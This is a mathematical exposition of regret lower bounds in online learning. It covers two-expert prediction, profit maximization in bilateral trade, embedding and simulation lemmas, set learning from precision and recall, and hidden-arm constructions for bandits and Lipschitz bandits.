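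All of this assumes that the learner knows the horizon. *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (Harvey, Liaw and colleagues, 2020) solves the case where the learner doesn't. The best regret guarantee that holds at every round $t$ is then about $0.65\sqrt t$.

| Two actions, full feedback | Multiple of $\sqrt T$ | Over 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from Pinsker's inequality, iid | 0.063 | 63 |
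| Best learner against the hardest biased coin | 0.265 | 265 |
| Minimax regret against an adversary, known horizon | 0.399 | 399 |
| Guarantee of Multiplicative Weights, known horizon | 0.589 | 589 |
| Best guarantee at every round, unknown horizon | 0.653 | 653 |

The bound from Pinsker's inequality is about a quarter of the best learner's regret against the biased coin, but it has the right order, and the method needs only a divergence, which is usually easy to compute. Multiplicative Weights guarantees regret at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln n}$ for $n$ actions, which is $0.589\sqrt{T}$ for two. According to Greenstreet and colleagues, its regret comes close to this guarantee for every fixed $n$ when $T$ is large, so the difference between 0.589 and 0.399 comes from the algorithm, not its analysis.

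### The same coin in profit maximization

Di Gregorio and colleagues use the biased coin to show that a broker who maximizes profit also has regret of order $\sqrt T$, even with iid valuations. The broker again chooses a region $A$ of valuation pairs that trade. If a pair is in $A$, it must stay in $A$ when the seller's value falls or the buyer's value rises. In each round the valuations are either $(0,1)$ or $(1/4,3/4)$. The pair $(0,1)$ has probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ in environment $P^1$ and $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ in $P^2$.

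Two mechanisms matter here:

- $M_1$ trades only if the valuations are exactly $(0,1)$. The buyer pays 1 and the seller receives 0.
- $M_2$ trades if the seller's value is at most 1/4 and the buyer's is at least 3/4. The buyer pays 3/4 and the seller receives 1/4.

| Valuations | Probability in $P^1$ | Probability in $P^2$ | Profit of $M_1$ | Profit of $M_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,1)$ | $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ | $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ | 1 | 1/2 |
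| $(1/4,3/4)$ | $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ | $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ | 0 | 1/2 |

On average, $M_1$ earns $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ in $P^1$ and $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ in $P^2$, while $M_2$ earns $1/2$ in both. So $M_1$ is better than $M_2$ by $\varepsilon/2$ in $P^1$ and worse by $\varepsilon/2$ in $P^2$.

The broker has infinitely many other mechanisms, and the proof must show that none of them does well in both environments. This follows from the domination lemma, which states that for every mechanism $M$, either $M_1$ or $M_2$ earns at least as much as $M$ on both valuation pairs. The lemma's proof has two cases, depending on whether the region $A$ of $M$ contains $(1/4,3/4)$.

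If it doesn't, $M$ earns nothing on $(1/4,3/4)$. On $(0,1)$ it earns at most 1, since the buyer never pays more than 1 and the seller never receives less than 0. $M_1$ earns 0 on $(1/4,3/4)$ and 1 on $(0,1)$, so it does at least as well.

If $A$ contains $(1/4,3/4)$, it must also contain every pair with a seller's value of at most 1/4 and a buyer's value of at least 3/4. The boundary of $A$ determines the payments, so on either pair the buyer pays at most 3/4 and the seller receives at least 1/4. The profit is then at most 1/2 on each pair, and $M_2$ earns exactly 1/2 on both.

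The lemma reflects a general trade-off that Di Gregorio and colleagues point out. A smaller region produces fewer trades, but each remaining trade earns at least as much as before.

The broker sees both valuations after every round whichever mechanism it used, so replacing $M$ by the better of $M_1$ and $M_2$ costs it no information. We can therefore assume that it only ever plays these two, and the game becomes prediction with two experts, with one change. The profits of $M_1$ and $M_2$ differ by 1/2 in every round, whereas the rewards of the two experts differ by 1. Every regret is halved, and the broker's average regret over the two environments is

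$$\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\Big(\mathbb{E}^1[N_2]+\mathbb{E}^2[N_1]\Big)\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{4}\,T\,\big(1-2\varepsilon\sqrt T\big)=\frac{\sqrt T}{32}\qquad\text{for }\varepsilon=\frac{1}{4\sqrt T}.$$

Di Gregorio and colleagues state the bound as $\sqrt T/16$, but their inequalities give $\sqrt T/32$. The last steps of their proof replace the factor $\varepsilon/4$ with $\varepsilon/2$ without justification. The error doesn't affect the order of growth.

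Their constant is nevertheless correct, because the proof is wasteful in two places. The divergence for one toss is at most $0.58\,\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon\le1/2$, well below the $2\varepsilon^2$ they use. And the learner has only $t-1$ samples in round $t$, not $T$, which reduces the sum of the errors by a third. With both corrections the average regret is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\,T\,\big(1-0.72\,\varepsilon\sqrt T\big),$$

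and $\varepsilon=0.7/\sqrt T$ makes this at least $0.086\sqrt T$ for every $T\ge2$, which is more than $\sqrt T/16$.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues embed the two-expert game in gain from trade as well, with independent valuations and bounded densities.

### Why the two best mechanisms must be far apart

As with the densities $f$ and $g$, the proof requires that no action do well in both environments, which is a stronger condition than having different best actions. Here, every action's shortfalls in the two environments must add up to at least order $\varepsilon$. In the profit example, the total is at least $\varepsilon/2$ for every mechanism, by the domination lemma.

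A compromise between $M_1$ and $M_2$ fails because the profit drops sharply in between. Consider mechanisms that trade if the seller's value is at most $x$ and the buyer's is at least $1-x$, so that $x=0$ gives $M_1$ and $x=1/4$ gives $M_2$. If both valuation pairs are equally likely, the average profits are:

| $x$ | 0 | 0.125 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average profit | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

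As soon as $x$ falls below 1/4, the broker loses every trade with the pair $(1/4,3/4)$, while the profit from the other pair rises only gradually. Di Gregorio and colleagues note that a broker who searches by making small changes to its current mechanism therefore also fails.

The same coin does not force regret of order $\sqrt T$ if the two optima lie close together on a smooth curve. In Orabona's guessing game with squared error, let the number be 1 with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ in one environment and $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ in the other, and 0 otherwise. The best guess in each environment equals that probability. The learner can't tell which environment it is in, but always guessing 1/2 loses only $\varepsilon^2/4$ more per round than the best guess. For $\varepsilon=1/(4\sqrt T)$, that comes to 1/64 over the whole game, for any $T$. The learner has as little information as the broker,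 but it has an action that is nearly optimal in both environments, so its regret can grow as slowly as $\log T$.

### The matching upper bound

For iid valuations, the algorithm of Di Gregorio and colleagues, which plays a simplified version of the best region so far, has regret of at most $C\sqrt{T\log^3T}$ for some constant $C$. This matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, even though the broker chooses from a huge set of mechanisms rather than two.

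The boundary of the best region so far can always follow a grid drawn through the observed valuations. Each horizontal piece of the boundary adds the payments of the buyers it prices, and each vertical piece subtracts the payments to the sellers. Finding the best region is therefore a shortest-path problem, which a computer can solve quickly. To simplify the region, the algorithm lays a regular grid over it, keeps the points where the boundary crosses this grid, and joins them with horizontal and vertical steps.

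The analysis has to show that the simplified region's profit on past valuations is close to its profit on new ones. With a regular grid of spacing $\delta$, there are roughly $e^{(\log t)/\delta}$ candidate regions after $t$ rounds. Estimating all their profits at once gives an error of about $\sqrt{\log T/(\delta t)}$, and the simplification adds another $\delta$. The two errors balance at $\delta\approx t^{-1/3}$, and summing these errors over all rounds gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, which is too large.

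To reach $\sqrt T$, Di Gregorio and colleagues use chaining. They start from a rectangle and refine its boundary in steps, halving $\delta$ each time. At each step they estimate the change in profit instead of the profit itself, because small changes are easier to estimate. One obstacle is that a refinement may exclude a valuation pair that used to trade, which drops the profit on that pair to zero. They prove that either the refinement loses a lot of profit on average, so the algorithm will almost never choose it, or such drops are rare enough to keep the estimates accurate. The error after $t$ rounds is then of order $1/\sqrt t$ up to logarithms. Since the coin instance rules out anything better, about $1/\delta^2$ samples are necessary and sufficient to find a mechanism within $\delta$ of the best, again up to logarithms.

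The upper and lower bounds match only in their order of growth. The lower bound has a constant below 0.1, while the constants in the upper bound multiply to more than 600,000, not counting the logarithmic factors. With natural logarithms, the upper bound is vacuous until $T$ exceeds $10^{16}$.

The lower-bound instance uses two exact valuation pairs, but the problem remains hard without them. In *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary*, Di Gregorio, Fusco and colleagues (2026) prove a regret lower bound of $\frac{3}{128}\sqrt T$ for valuations whose density is capped at a fixed limit above 48. Regret of order $\sqrt T\log T$ is achievable in their setting, even though an adversary may change the distribution from round to round.

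The upper bound does depend on what the broker sees. $M_1$ and $M_2$ amount to offering the seller one price and the buyer another, so the $\sqrt T$ lower bound also holds for a broker who can only post two prices and see whether a trade happens. *Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Brüstle, Di Gregorio and colleagues, 2026) shows that this broker's minimax regret is larger, of order $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithms, even when the two valuations are independent of each other and iid across rounds.

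## Carrying a lower bound from one game to another

We proved the lower bound for the broker's profit by turning every learner for that game into a learner for two experts, then applying the known bound for two experts. This kind of translation is called an embedding. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove two general lemmas about when an embedding is valid and use them to derive several of their lower bounds for bilateral trade.

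### The Embedding Lemma

Write a game as $G=(X,Y,Z,\rho,\varphi,\mathcal P)$, with actions $X$, outcomes $Y$, reward function $\rho$ and feedback function $\varphi$ as before, and with $Z$ for the set of possible feedback and $\mathcal P$ for the set of allowed environments. Let $G$ be the new game, for which we want a lower bound, and let $\tilde G$ be the old game, for which we already have one. In every environment of both games, the outcomes must be independent across rounds. An embedding consists of three maps:

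- $f:X\to\tilde X$ gives each new action an old action as its stand-in.
- $g:\tilde Z\to Z$ turns old feedback into new feedback.
- $h:\tilde{\mathcal P}\to\mathcal P$ turns each old environment into a new one.

The maps must satisfy three conditions for every old environment $\tilde P$ and its translation $P=h(\tilde P)$:

1. The best fixed action earns at least as much in the new game as in the old one: $\ \sup_{\tilde x}\sum_t\mathbb E_{\tilde P}[\tilde\rho(\tilde x,\tilde Y_t)]\le\sup_x\sum_t\mathbb E_P[\rho(x,Y_t)]$.
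2. Every stand-in earns at least as much as the action it replaces: $\ \mathbb E_{\tilde P}[\tilde\rho(f(x),\tilde Y_t)]\ge\mathbb E_P[\rho(x,Y_t)]$ for every new action $x$ and round $t$.
3. The translated feedback looks right: $g\big(\tilde\varphi(f(x),\tilde Y_t)\big)$ under $\tilde P$ has the same distribution as $\varphi(x,Y_t)$ under $P$, for every $x$ and $t$.

Then $R_T^\star(G)\ge R_T^\star(\tilde G)$.

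To prove this, take any learner for the new game and use it to play the old one. When the learner chooses $x$, we play $f(x)$, and when the old game returns feedback $\tilde z$, we pass $g(\tilde z)$ to the learner. By condition 3 and induction over rounds, the learner's actions and feedback have the same distribution as in the new game. By condition 2, we earn at least as much on average as the learner would in the new game, and by condition 1 our benchmark is no higher. Our regret in $\tilde P$ is therefore at most the learner's regret in $P$, so every learner for $G$ has worst-case regret of at least $R_T^\star(\tilde G)$.

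Condition 3 compares the feedback one round at a time, which is why the outcomes have to be independent across rounds. Suppose the old game tosses a single coin before play and shows the result in every round, while the new game tosses a new coin each round. In each round, heads appears with probability 1/2 in both games, so the condition holds, but a learner could easily tell the games apart from their histories.

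Condition 2 also applies to the best new action, so that action can't earn more than the best old one. Together with condition 1, this makes the two best totals equal. The embedding may still raise the rewards of the other actions.

Authors often make the same argument without stating a lemma. In *Fair Online Bilateral Trade* (2024), the reward is the smaller of the seller's and the buyer's gains. The proof maps each price to one of three actions in a finite game and generates the feedback the broker would have seen at that price. The regret in the finite game is then at most the regret in the trading game.

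### Removing feedback that carries no information

A hard instance often produces feedback that is mostly irrelevant. The Simulation Lemma removes it. Suppose the feedback has two parts, $v$ and $w$, and the outcomes are again independent across rounds. Split the actions into two groups, $I$ and $U$:

- After an action in $I$, the part $w$ is independent of $v$, and its distribution is the same in every environment.
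- After an action in $U$, the whole feedback has the same distribution in every environment.

Let $G'$ be the same game, except that the learner sees only $v$ after an action in $I$ and a fixed symbol after an action in $U$. Then $R_T^\star(G)\ge R_T^\star(G')$.

For the proof, we again run a learner for $G$ in the game with less feedback. We know the distribution of the missing feedback, so we can draw it at random and pass it to the learner. The learner's histories and rewards then have the same distribution as in $G$. In the formal model, a learner gets one uniform random number between 0 and 1 per round, but the simulation needs two independent ones, one for the learner's decision and one for the simulated feedback. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues get both from a single number by splitting its binary digits. For example, 0.101101 gives 0.110 from the odd-numbered digits and 0.011 from the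 even-numbered digits.

The reverse inequality also holds, because a learner with the full feedback can ignore part of it. Removing uninformative feedback therefore doesn't change the minimax regret.

The densities $f$ and $g$ that produce the same feedback at every price are an extreme case. Every price is in $U$, so the lemma removes all the feedback in one step. This leaves a game of matching pennies without feedback, with rewards of 1/3 and 1/4, in which regret is at least $T/24$.

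*Prudent-Banker* (2026) uses simulated feedback to relate bandits whose feedback arrives late to batched bandits, where the learner sees its losses only at the end of each block of rounds. In the hard instance, the early losses are all 0, so the batched learner can give them to the delayed algorithm before play starts. It then plays the remaining rounds block by block and passes each loss to the delayed algorithm when it is due. Both games produce the same history, so the regret is the same.

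### What to check

An embedding proof comes down to checking the actions, the feedback and the environments.

Every new action needs an old action that does at least as well, which is what the domination lemma provides for the broker's profit. Joint ads are another example. Di Gregorio and colleagues, in their work on smooth adversaries, embed the joint-ads problem in the broker's profit problem. One way to do this is to turn the advertisers' values $v_1$ and $v_2$ into the valuations

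$$s=\frac{1-v_1}{2},\qquad b=\frac{1+v_2}{2}.$$

If the advertisers would pay $p_1$ and $p_2$, the seller receives $(1-p_1)/2$ and the buyer pays $(1+p_2)/2$, so the broker's profit is half the website's revenue. The broker also has mechanisms with no joint-ads counterpart, because its trading region can include sellers above 1/2 and buyers below 1/2, who never appear. Removing them from the region can only lower what the seller receives and raise what the buyer pays. Every trading mechanism therefore has a joint-ads mechanism that does at least as well, and the $\sqrt T$ lower bound for joint ads carries over.

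An embedding also turns algorithms for the new game into algorithms for the old one. Di Gregorio and colleagues' algorithm for the broker therefore gives an algorithm for joint ads, which lowers the best known regret against smooth adversaries from order $T^{2/3}$ to order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

The learner must be able to generate the new game's feedback from the old game's feedback. The map $g$ can discard extra information, and the learner can add noise from a known distribution, but $g$ cannot supply information missing from the old feedback.

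Finally, the translated environments must be allowed in the new game. This is easy to check for the needle family, whose losses Zuo splits into a rising and a falling part, as the easier version of his problem requires. It is harder for bilateral trade. In a bandit problem we can choose each action's reward freely, but in trade we can choose only the distribution of the valuations, which determines the gains at all prices together. *Repeated Bilateral Trade Against a Smoothed Adversary* lists this dependence among the main obstacles to its lower bound.

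### From bilateral trade to two experts

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use both lemmas to prove that a broker with full feedback has regret of order $\sqrt T$ even if the two valuations are independent and have bounded densities. Their environments depend on a number $\varepsilon$ between $-1$ and 1:

$$f_{S,\varepsilon}=2(1+\varepsilon)\,\mathbb 1_{[0,\frac14]}+2(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb 1_{[\frac12,\frac34]},\qquad f_B=2\,\mathbb 1_{[\frac14,\frac12]\,\cup\,[\frac34,1]}.$$

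A seller's value is low (between 0 and 1/4) with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ and high (between 1/2 and 3/4) otherwise. A buyer's value is low (between 1/4 and 1/2) or high (between 3/4 and 1) with equal probability, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. The joint density never exceeds 8.

| Seller | Buyer | Average gain at price 1/4 | Average gain at price 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 1/4 | 0 |
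| low | high | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| high | low | 0 | 0 |
| high | high | 0 | 1/4 |

The price 1/4 earns $1/4+\varepsilon/4$ on average, and the price 3/4 earns $1/4+\varepsilon/8$. So 1/4 is better if $\varepsilon$ is positive and 3/4 is better if $\varepsilon$ is negative, in both cases by $|\varepsilon|/8$. The proof goes through a chain of games, none of them harder than the one before:

1. Allow only the environments above. The actions, rewards and feedback stay the same, and $h$ sends each environment to itself.
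2. Give every price up to 1/2 the reward of 1/4, and every higher price the reward of 3/4. No price loses by this. A price up to 1/2 can only trade with low sellers, and 1/4 trades with all of them and with every buyer. A price above 1/2 can only trade with high buyers, and 3/4 trades with all of them and with every seller. The best reward doesn't change.
3. Rewrite the feedback $(s,b)$ as a bit that shows whether the seller is low, her position within her group ($s$ or $s-1/2$), and $b$. The map $g$ recovers $(s,b)$ from these, so the broker knows exactly as much as before.
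4. Remove the position and the buyer's value. The position is uniform between 0 and 1/4 in both groups, and neither it nor $b$ depends on $\varepsilon$ or on the bit, so the Simulation Lemma applies. The broker now sees only the bit.
5. Merge all prices up to 1/2 into action 1 and all higher prices into action 2, and average the rewards over the buyer's value.

The last game has two actions and two outcomes:

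| Outcome | Probability | Reward of action 1 | Reward of action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low seller | $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| High seller | $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ | 0 | 1/8 |

Action 1 is ahead by 1/8 when the seller is low and behind by 1/8 when she is high, and the broker sees which happened. This is the two-expert game with a biased coin and with all differences scaled down to 1/8. (Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues print 3/8 and 1/2 in the second row. The differences are the same, so the regret is too.)

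### The constant in the bound

Every learner has regret of at least $\sqrt T/16$ against one of two biased coins, so the broker has regret of at least $\sqrt T/128$. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give a larger constant,

$$\frac{1}{8\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.050,$$

which is one eighth of Cover's value for two experts. But Cover's value applies to an adversary that can choose any sequence of winners, and the chain ends with independent tosses of one coin. Against such a coin, a learner that follows the current leader has regret of at most about $0.265\sqrt T$ when $T$ is large, so this chain can't give a constant above about 0.033. The stated constant already fails for the last game at $T=2$, where the formula gives 0.0705 but the same learner's regret is at most $1/16=0.0625$.

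The error doesn't affect the theorem, which states only that the regret is of order $\sqrt T$. An earlier version of the work, *A Regret Analysis of Bilateral Trade* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2021), has the same chain with a constant of 1/160, which is valid because it is smaller than 1/128.

### Many two-expert games in one

An embedding can also place many copies of a hard game inside one new game. *Online combinatorial optimization with stochastic decision sets and adversarial losses* (2026) does this for sleeping experts, a version of prediction with experts in which only some experts are available each round. The construction splits $d$ experts into $N=d/2$ pairs. Each round, one random pair is available, and the learner sees only that pair's losses. The benchmark may choose a different expert for each pair, so the total regret is the sum of the regrets in $N$ separate two-expert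 games.

Each of the $N/2$ pairs is awake for about $2T/N$ rounds and forces regret of order $\sqrt{T/N}$, so the total is of order $N\sqrt{T/N}=\sqrt{NT}$. With 100 experts and a million rounds, each of the 50 pairs is awake for about 20,000 rounds, and the combined lower bound is about seven times the bound for a single two-expert game of a million rounds.

### When the feedback leaks

An embedding can match the rewards almost perfectly and still fail. If each group in the trading instance above is replaced by its average value, low sellers have the value 0.125, high sellers have 0.625, and buyers have 0.375 or 0.875. The gains in the table stay the same, and the embedding still works. But it fails if the low sellers' value is raised to 0.125000001 only when $\varepsilon$ is negative.

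Over a million rounds, this changes the total reward of any price by at most 0.001. But the broker sees the exact valuations, so it learns the sign of $\varepsilon$ from the first low seller, which takes two rounds on average. With $\varepsilon=\pm0.00025$, the wrong price loses about 0.00003 per round, so the broker's total regret is below 0.0001. If the two-expert bound carried over, the regret would be at least $\sqrt T/128$, or about 7.8.

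Conditions 1 and 2 still hold to within a billionth per round, but condition 3 fails. In the old game the learner sees only that the seller is low. The map $g$ would have to turn this observation into 0.125 when $\varepsilon$ is positive and into 0.125000001 when $\varepsilon$ is negative, but $g$ must be the same in all environments.

In some games, how much the learner finds out depends on its action. *Market Making without Regret* (2024) studies a learner that quotes a price to buy an asset and a price to sell it. The natural hard instance hides a slightly better buying price among several others, as in a bandit problem. But the learner can also choose pairs of prices that earn less and reveal more, and the proof has to bound the regret for every way of combining them. The resulting lower bound on regret is of order $T^{2/3}$, even for iid outcomes.

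### Learning a set from precision and recall

A leak does not break the lower bound if the learner gains too little from it over the whole game. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2026) prove a linear lower bound for a game with such a leak in *Online Set Learning from Precision and Recall Feedback*. The learner wants to identify an unknown target set of items, such as the dishes on a menu that a customer would like. Each round, it predicts a set. With probability 1/2, it sees a random item from its prediction and learns whether the item is in the target. Otherwise, it sees a random item from the target and checks whether the item is in its prediction. In either case, it earns 1 if the item is in both sets.

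The expected reward of a set is therefore the average of its precision (the fraction of the prediction that is in the target) and its recall (the fraction of the target that is in the prediction). The benchmark is the best set in a given class, and a proper learner may predict only sets from this class.

In the hard instance, the class consists of $k$ disjoint sets of $n$ items each, and all $kn$ items are available. The target contains half of the items, spread almost evenly. There are two environments:

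- In environment I, the target contains a fraction $1/2+\varepsilon$ of the set $N_1$ and slightly less than half of each other set.
- In environment II, it contains the same fraction of $N_1$, but also a fraction $1/2+2\varepsilon$ of one other set, which the learner rarely plays in environment I.

Every set in the class has precision of about 1/2 and recall of about $1/k$, so it earns about 1/4 per round when $k$ is large. Playing a set is like pulling one arm of a bandit, since the learner sees a coin toss whose bias is the set's precision. The game differs from a bandit in two ways:

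- The target is fixed, so an item that came up twice would have the same label both times. Cohen and colleagues make $n$ far larger than $T$, so that repeats almost never happen, and replace the labels by independent coin tosses.
- The random items from the target give information about every set, whichever set the learner played. But the better set in environment II supplies such an item with probability $(1+4\varepsilon)/k$ instead of about $1/k$. The KL divergence from this is only of order $\varepsilon^2/k$ per round.

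In environment I, the learner plays the better set at most $T/(k-1)$ times on average, so the labels also give little information. Over all $T$ rounds, the divergence between the two environments is at most $40\,\varepsilon^2T/k$. For $k\le T$, choosing $\varepsilon=\sqrt{k/(80T)}$ keeps the divergence at most 1/2 and gives regret of order $\sqrt{kT}$, as in a bandit with $k$ arms. When $k=T$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.11 for any horizon, and the regret in one of the two environments is at least about $T/240$.

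This happens even though the class has VC dimension 1, the same as thresholds. A proper learner fails because it can learn a set's precision only by playing it, and it must choose among $T$ sets that all earn about 1/4. Good predictions are easy to find outside the class. Predicting all available items has recall 1 and precision 1/2, which earns 3/4 per round. Even the empty set earns 1/2, because its precision is 1 by convention.

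A learner allowed to predict any set therefore earns far more than the benchmark in this instance, so its regret is negative. Condition 2 of the Embedding Lemma fails because no arm earns 3/4, which leaves the prediction "all items" without a stand-in. The linear lower bound applies only to proper learners.

Cohen and colleagues use this in an algorithm that may leave the class. It first estimates the recall of every set at once, using the random items from the target, and discards sets with low recall. It then plays one promising set to estimate the size of the target from the identity

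$$|\text{target}|=\frac{\text{precision}(N)\cdot|N|}{\text{recall}(N)},$$

where $N$ contains only available items. Once the algorithm knows the target's size, it can calculate the precision of the other sets without playing them. If no set looks good enough, it predicts the empty set for the rest of the game. Otherwise it plays the set with the highest estimated reward and keeps updating its estimates.

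Up to logarithmic factors, the regret for a class of VC dimension $d$ is of order $d^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, and it improves to $\sqrt{dT}$ if the best set in the class earns more than 1/2 by a constant margin. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether $\sqrt{dT}$ is possible in general.

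## Many-armed bandits and a small region hidden in a continuum

Cohen and colleagues' set-learning bound has the form $\sqrt{kT}$ because their hard instance behaves like a bandit with $k$ arms. The bandit bound combines the needle family with the biased coin by making one unknown action among many only slightly better than the rest.

### One raised arm among K

The learner has $K$ actions, called arms. In each round it pulls one arm and observes only that arm's reward, which is 0 or 1. In the baseline environment $P^0$, every arm has reward 1 with probability $1/2$. In environment $P^k$, arm $k$ has reward 1 with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$ and the other arms are unchanged. We draw $k$ uniformly at random, and by Yao's principle we can assume the learner is deterministic.

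Let $N_k$ be the number of times the learner pulls arm $k$. Its regret in $P^k$ is $\varepsilon\,(T-\mathbb E^k[N_k])$, so we need to show that it rarely pulls the raised arm. In the baseline, the $K$ counts sum to $T$, so the average arm gets only $T/K$ pulls. A change of measure, as in the two-expert proof, carries this over to $P^k$. The difference is that a bandit learner gets evidence about arm $k$ only when it pulls that arm. The KL divergence between its histories in $P^0$ and $P^k$ is therefore $-\frac12\ln(1-4\varepsilon^2)$ times $\mathbb E^0[N_k]$, not times $T$, and Pinsker's inequality gives

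$$\mathbb E^k[N_k]\ \le\ \mathbb E^0[N_k]+\frac T2\sqrt{-\ln(1-4\varepsilon^2)\,\mathbb E^0[N_k]} .$$

We now average over $k$. The first term becomes $T/K$, and the square root is at most its value at $T/K$, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. For $\varepsilon\le 1/4$, the average regret is then at least

$$\varepsilon T\Big(1-\frac1K-1.08\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac TK}\Big).$$

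With $\varepsilon=\frac14\sqrt{K/T}$ and $2\le K\le T$, this is at least $\sqrt{KT}/18$. For large $K$ the constant rises to about 0.18.

With 100 arms and a million rounds, the raised arm's mean reward is 0.0025 higher than the others'. A learner that spreads its pulls evenly tries each arm 10,000 times and gets, on average, about 25 more rewards from the raised arm than from each of the others, but chance moves each arm's total by about 50. The bound gives regret of at least 1,800.

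Testing one arm takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pulls, each with regret $\varepsilon$, so testing all $K$ arms gives total regret of about $K/\varepsilon$. Not testing gives regret of about $\varepsilon T$. Choosing $\varepsilon=\sqrt{K/T}$ balances the two, making both about $\sqrt{KT}$.

*On Thompson Sampling for Smoother-than-Lipschitz Bandits* (2020) attributes the $\sqrt{KT}$ lower bound to Auer and colleagues (2002). Audibert and Bubeck's 2009 algorithm MOSS matches it up to a constant factor, with regret of at most $49\sqrt{KT}$.

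### From a small gap to a needle

The bound becomes linear in $T$ when $K$ grows in proportion to $T$. With $K=T$, the formula gives $\varepsilon=1/4$ for every horizon, and the regret is at least about $0.18\,T$. Each arm gets one pull on average, and one coin toss isn't enough to distinguish a probability of 3/4 from 1/2.

If $K$ is much larger than $T$, the learner never tries most arms, and the last two terms in the bracket vanish. The regret then approaches $\varepsilon T$ for any fixed $\varepsilon$ up to 1/4. The same argument extends to any $\varepsilon$ below 1/2 if the constant 1.08 is replaced by a larger one. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 1/2, this recovers the $T/2$ limit of the noiseless needle family, which we proved just by counting misses.

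Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal use the term "needle in haystack" even for small gaps. In *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2008), their lemma of that name bounds the average number of pulls of the hidden arm by

$$\frac TK+O\Big(\varepsilon T\sqrt{\frac TK}\Big),$$

which is the calculation above. If $K$ grows slightly faster than $\varepsilon^2T$, the learner spends a vanishing fraction of its rounds on the needle. So what makes an arm a needle is the number of arms relative to $\varepsilon^2T$, and a large gap is not necessary.

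### A bump whose height depends on its width

Suppose the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the expected reward is a Lipschitz function of the action, changing by at most $|x-y|$ between actions $x$ and $y$. This condition rules out needles of constant height, as a bounded density does in bilateral trade.

A small bump can still hide. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook by Aleksandrs Slivkins, cuts the interval into $K$ cells of width $h=1/K$. The expected reward is 1/2 everywhere except in one cell with centre $x^*$, where it is

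$$\mu(x)=\frac12+\max\Big(0,\ \frac1{2K}-|x-x^*|\Big).$$

The bump has height $\varepsilon=1/(2K)$, half its width. With arms, the adversary could choose their number and the height separately, but here the number of cells determines the height. More cells make the bump harder to find but also less valuable.

To turn this into a bandit, we embed the $K$ arms as the $K$ cells. When the learner for the continuum plays $x$, we pull the arm of the cell containing $x$. The action $x$ may lie on the slope of the bump, where its reward is between 1/2 and $1/2+\varepsilon$. We therefore pass on the arm's payment with probability $1-2K|x-c|$, where $c$ is the centre of the cell, and otherwise toss a fair coin. In a flat cell both are fair coins, and in the raised cell the mixture has mean exactly $\mu(x)$. The learner sees the right feedback, and the arm earns at least as much as $x$, so the bandit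 bound carries over. Substituting $\varepsilon=1/(2K)$ gives regret of at least

$$\frac{T}{2K}\Big(1-\frac1K-0.54\sqrt{\frac{T}{K^3}}\Big).$$

With $K=T^{1/3}$, the lower bound on regret is about $0.23\,T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, there are 100 cells of width 0.01, the bump has height 0.005, and the regret is at least 2,250.

The next table shows why the exponent is 2/3. It lists the two regret values for a million rounds, ignoring constants. A good learner's regret is roughly the smaller of the two.

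| Cells $K$ | Bump height $\varepsilon$ | Cost of never finding the bump, $\varepsilon T$ | Cost of testing every cell, $K/\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 50,000 | 200 |
| 63 | 0.0079 | 7,900 | 7,900 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 500 | 2,000,000 |

The matching algorithm runs a bandit algorithm on only $T^{1/3}$ equally spaced actions. The nearest of these to the best action has regret at most about $T^{-1/3}$ per round, or $T^{2/3}$ in total, and the bandit algorithm's own regret is of order $\sqrt{T^{1/3}\cdot T}=T^{2/3}$.

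Other restrictions on the reward function change the height a bump can have, and with it the exponent. If the function has $r$ Lipschitz derivatives, a bump of width $h$ can only have height of order $h^{r+1}$. Setting $h^{r+1}=\sqrt{K/T}$ with $K=1/h$ gives regret of order

$$T^{(r+2)/(2r+3)},$$

which is the lower bound in *On Thompson Sampling for Smoother-than-Lipschitz Bandits*. The exponent is 2/3 for $r=0$ and 3/5 for $r=1$, and it approaches 1/2 as the function gets smoother. More dimensions have the opposite effect. A $d$-dimensional cube has $h^{-d}$ cells of width $h$, and the same balance gives $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$, or $T^{3/4}$ in the plane.

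*Multi-Agent Lipschitz Bandits* (2026) divides the space into $N$ regions, one for each of $N$ players, and repeats the construction in each by hiding a cone-shaped spike there. Each region is then a separate bandit problem, so the total regret is at least of order $N\sqrt{K'T}$, where $K'$ is the number of possible spike positions in a region.

### Posted prices

According to the literature that builds on them, Kleinberg and Leighton's 2003 work on pricing and Kleinberg's 2004 work on bandits with a continuum of arms were the first to use a hidden cell. In the pricing problem, a seller posts a price $p$ to a new buyer each round, earns $p$ if the buyer accepts, and sees only whether the buyer accepts. Kleinberg and Leighton showed that the regret against the best fixed price is of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, when an adversary chooses the buyers' values.

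In pricing, the height of the bump is limited even without assumptions about the buyers. Suppose half of them value the good at 0, and the others' values are distributed so that any price $p$ between 1/2 and 1 sells with probability $1/(4p)$. Every price in this range then earns 1/4 on average, which is the flat baseline. To hide a bump, we pick a narrow cell of prices and raise every buyer's value that falls in the cell to the cell's upper end.

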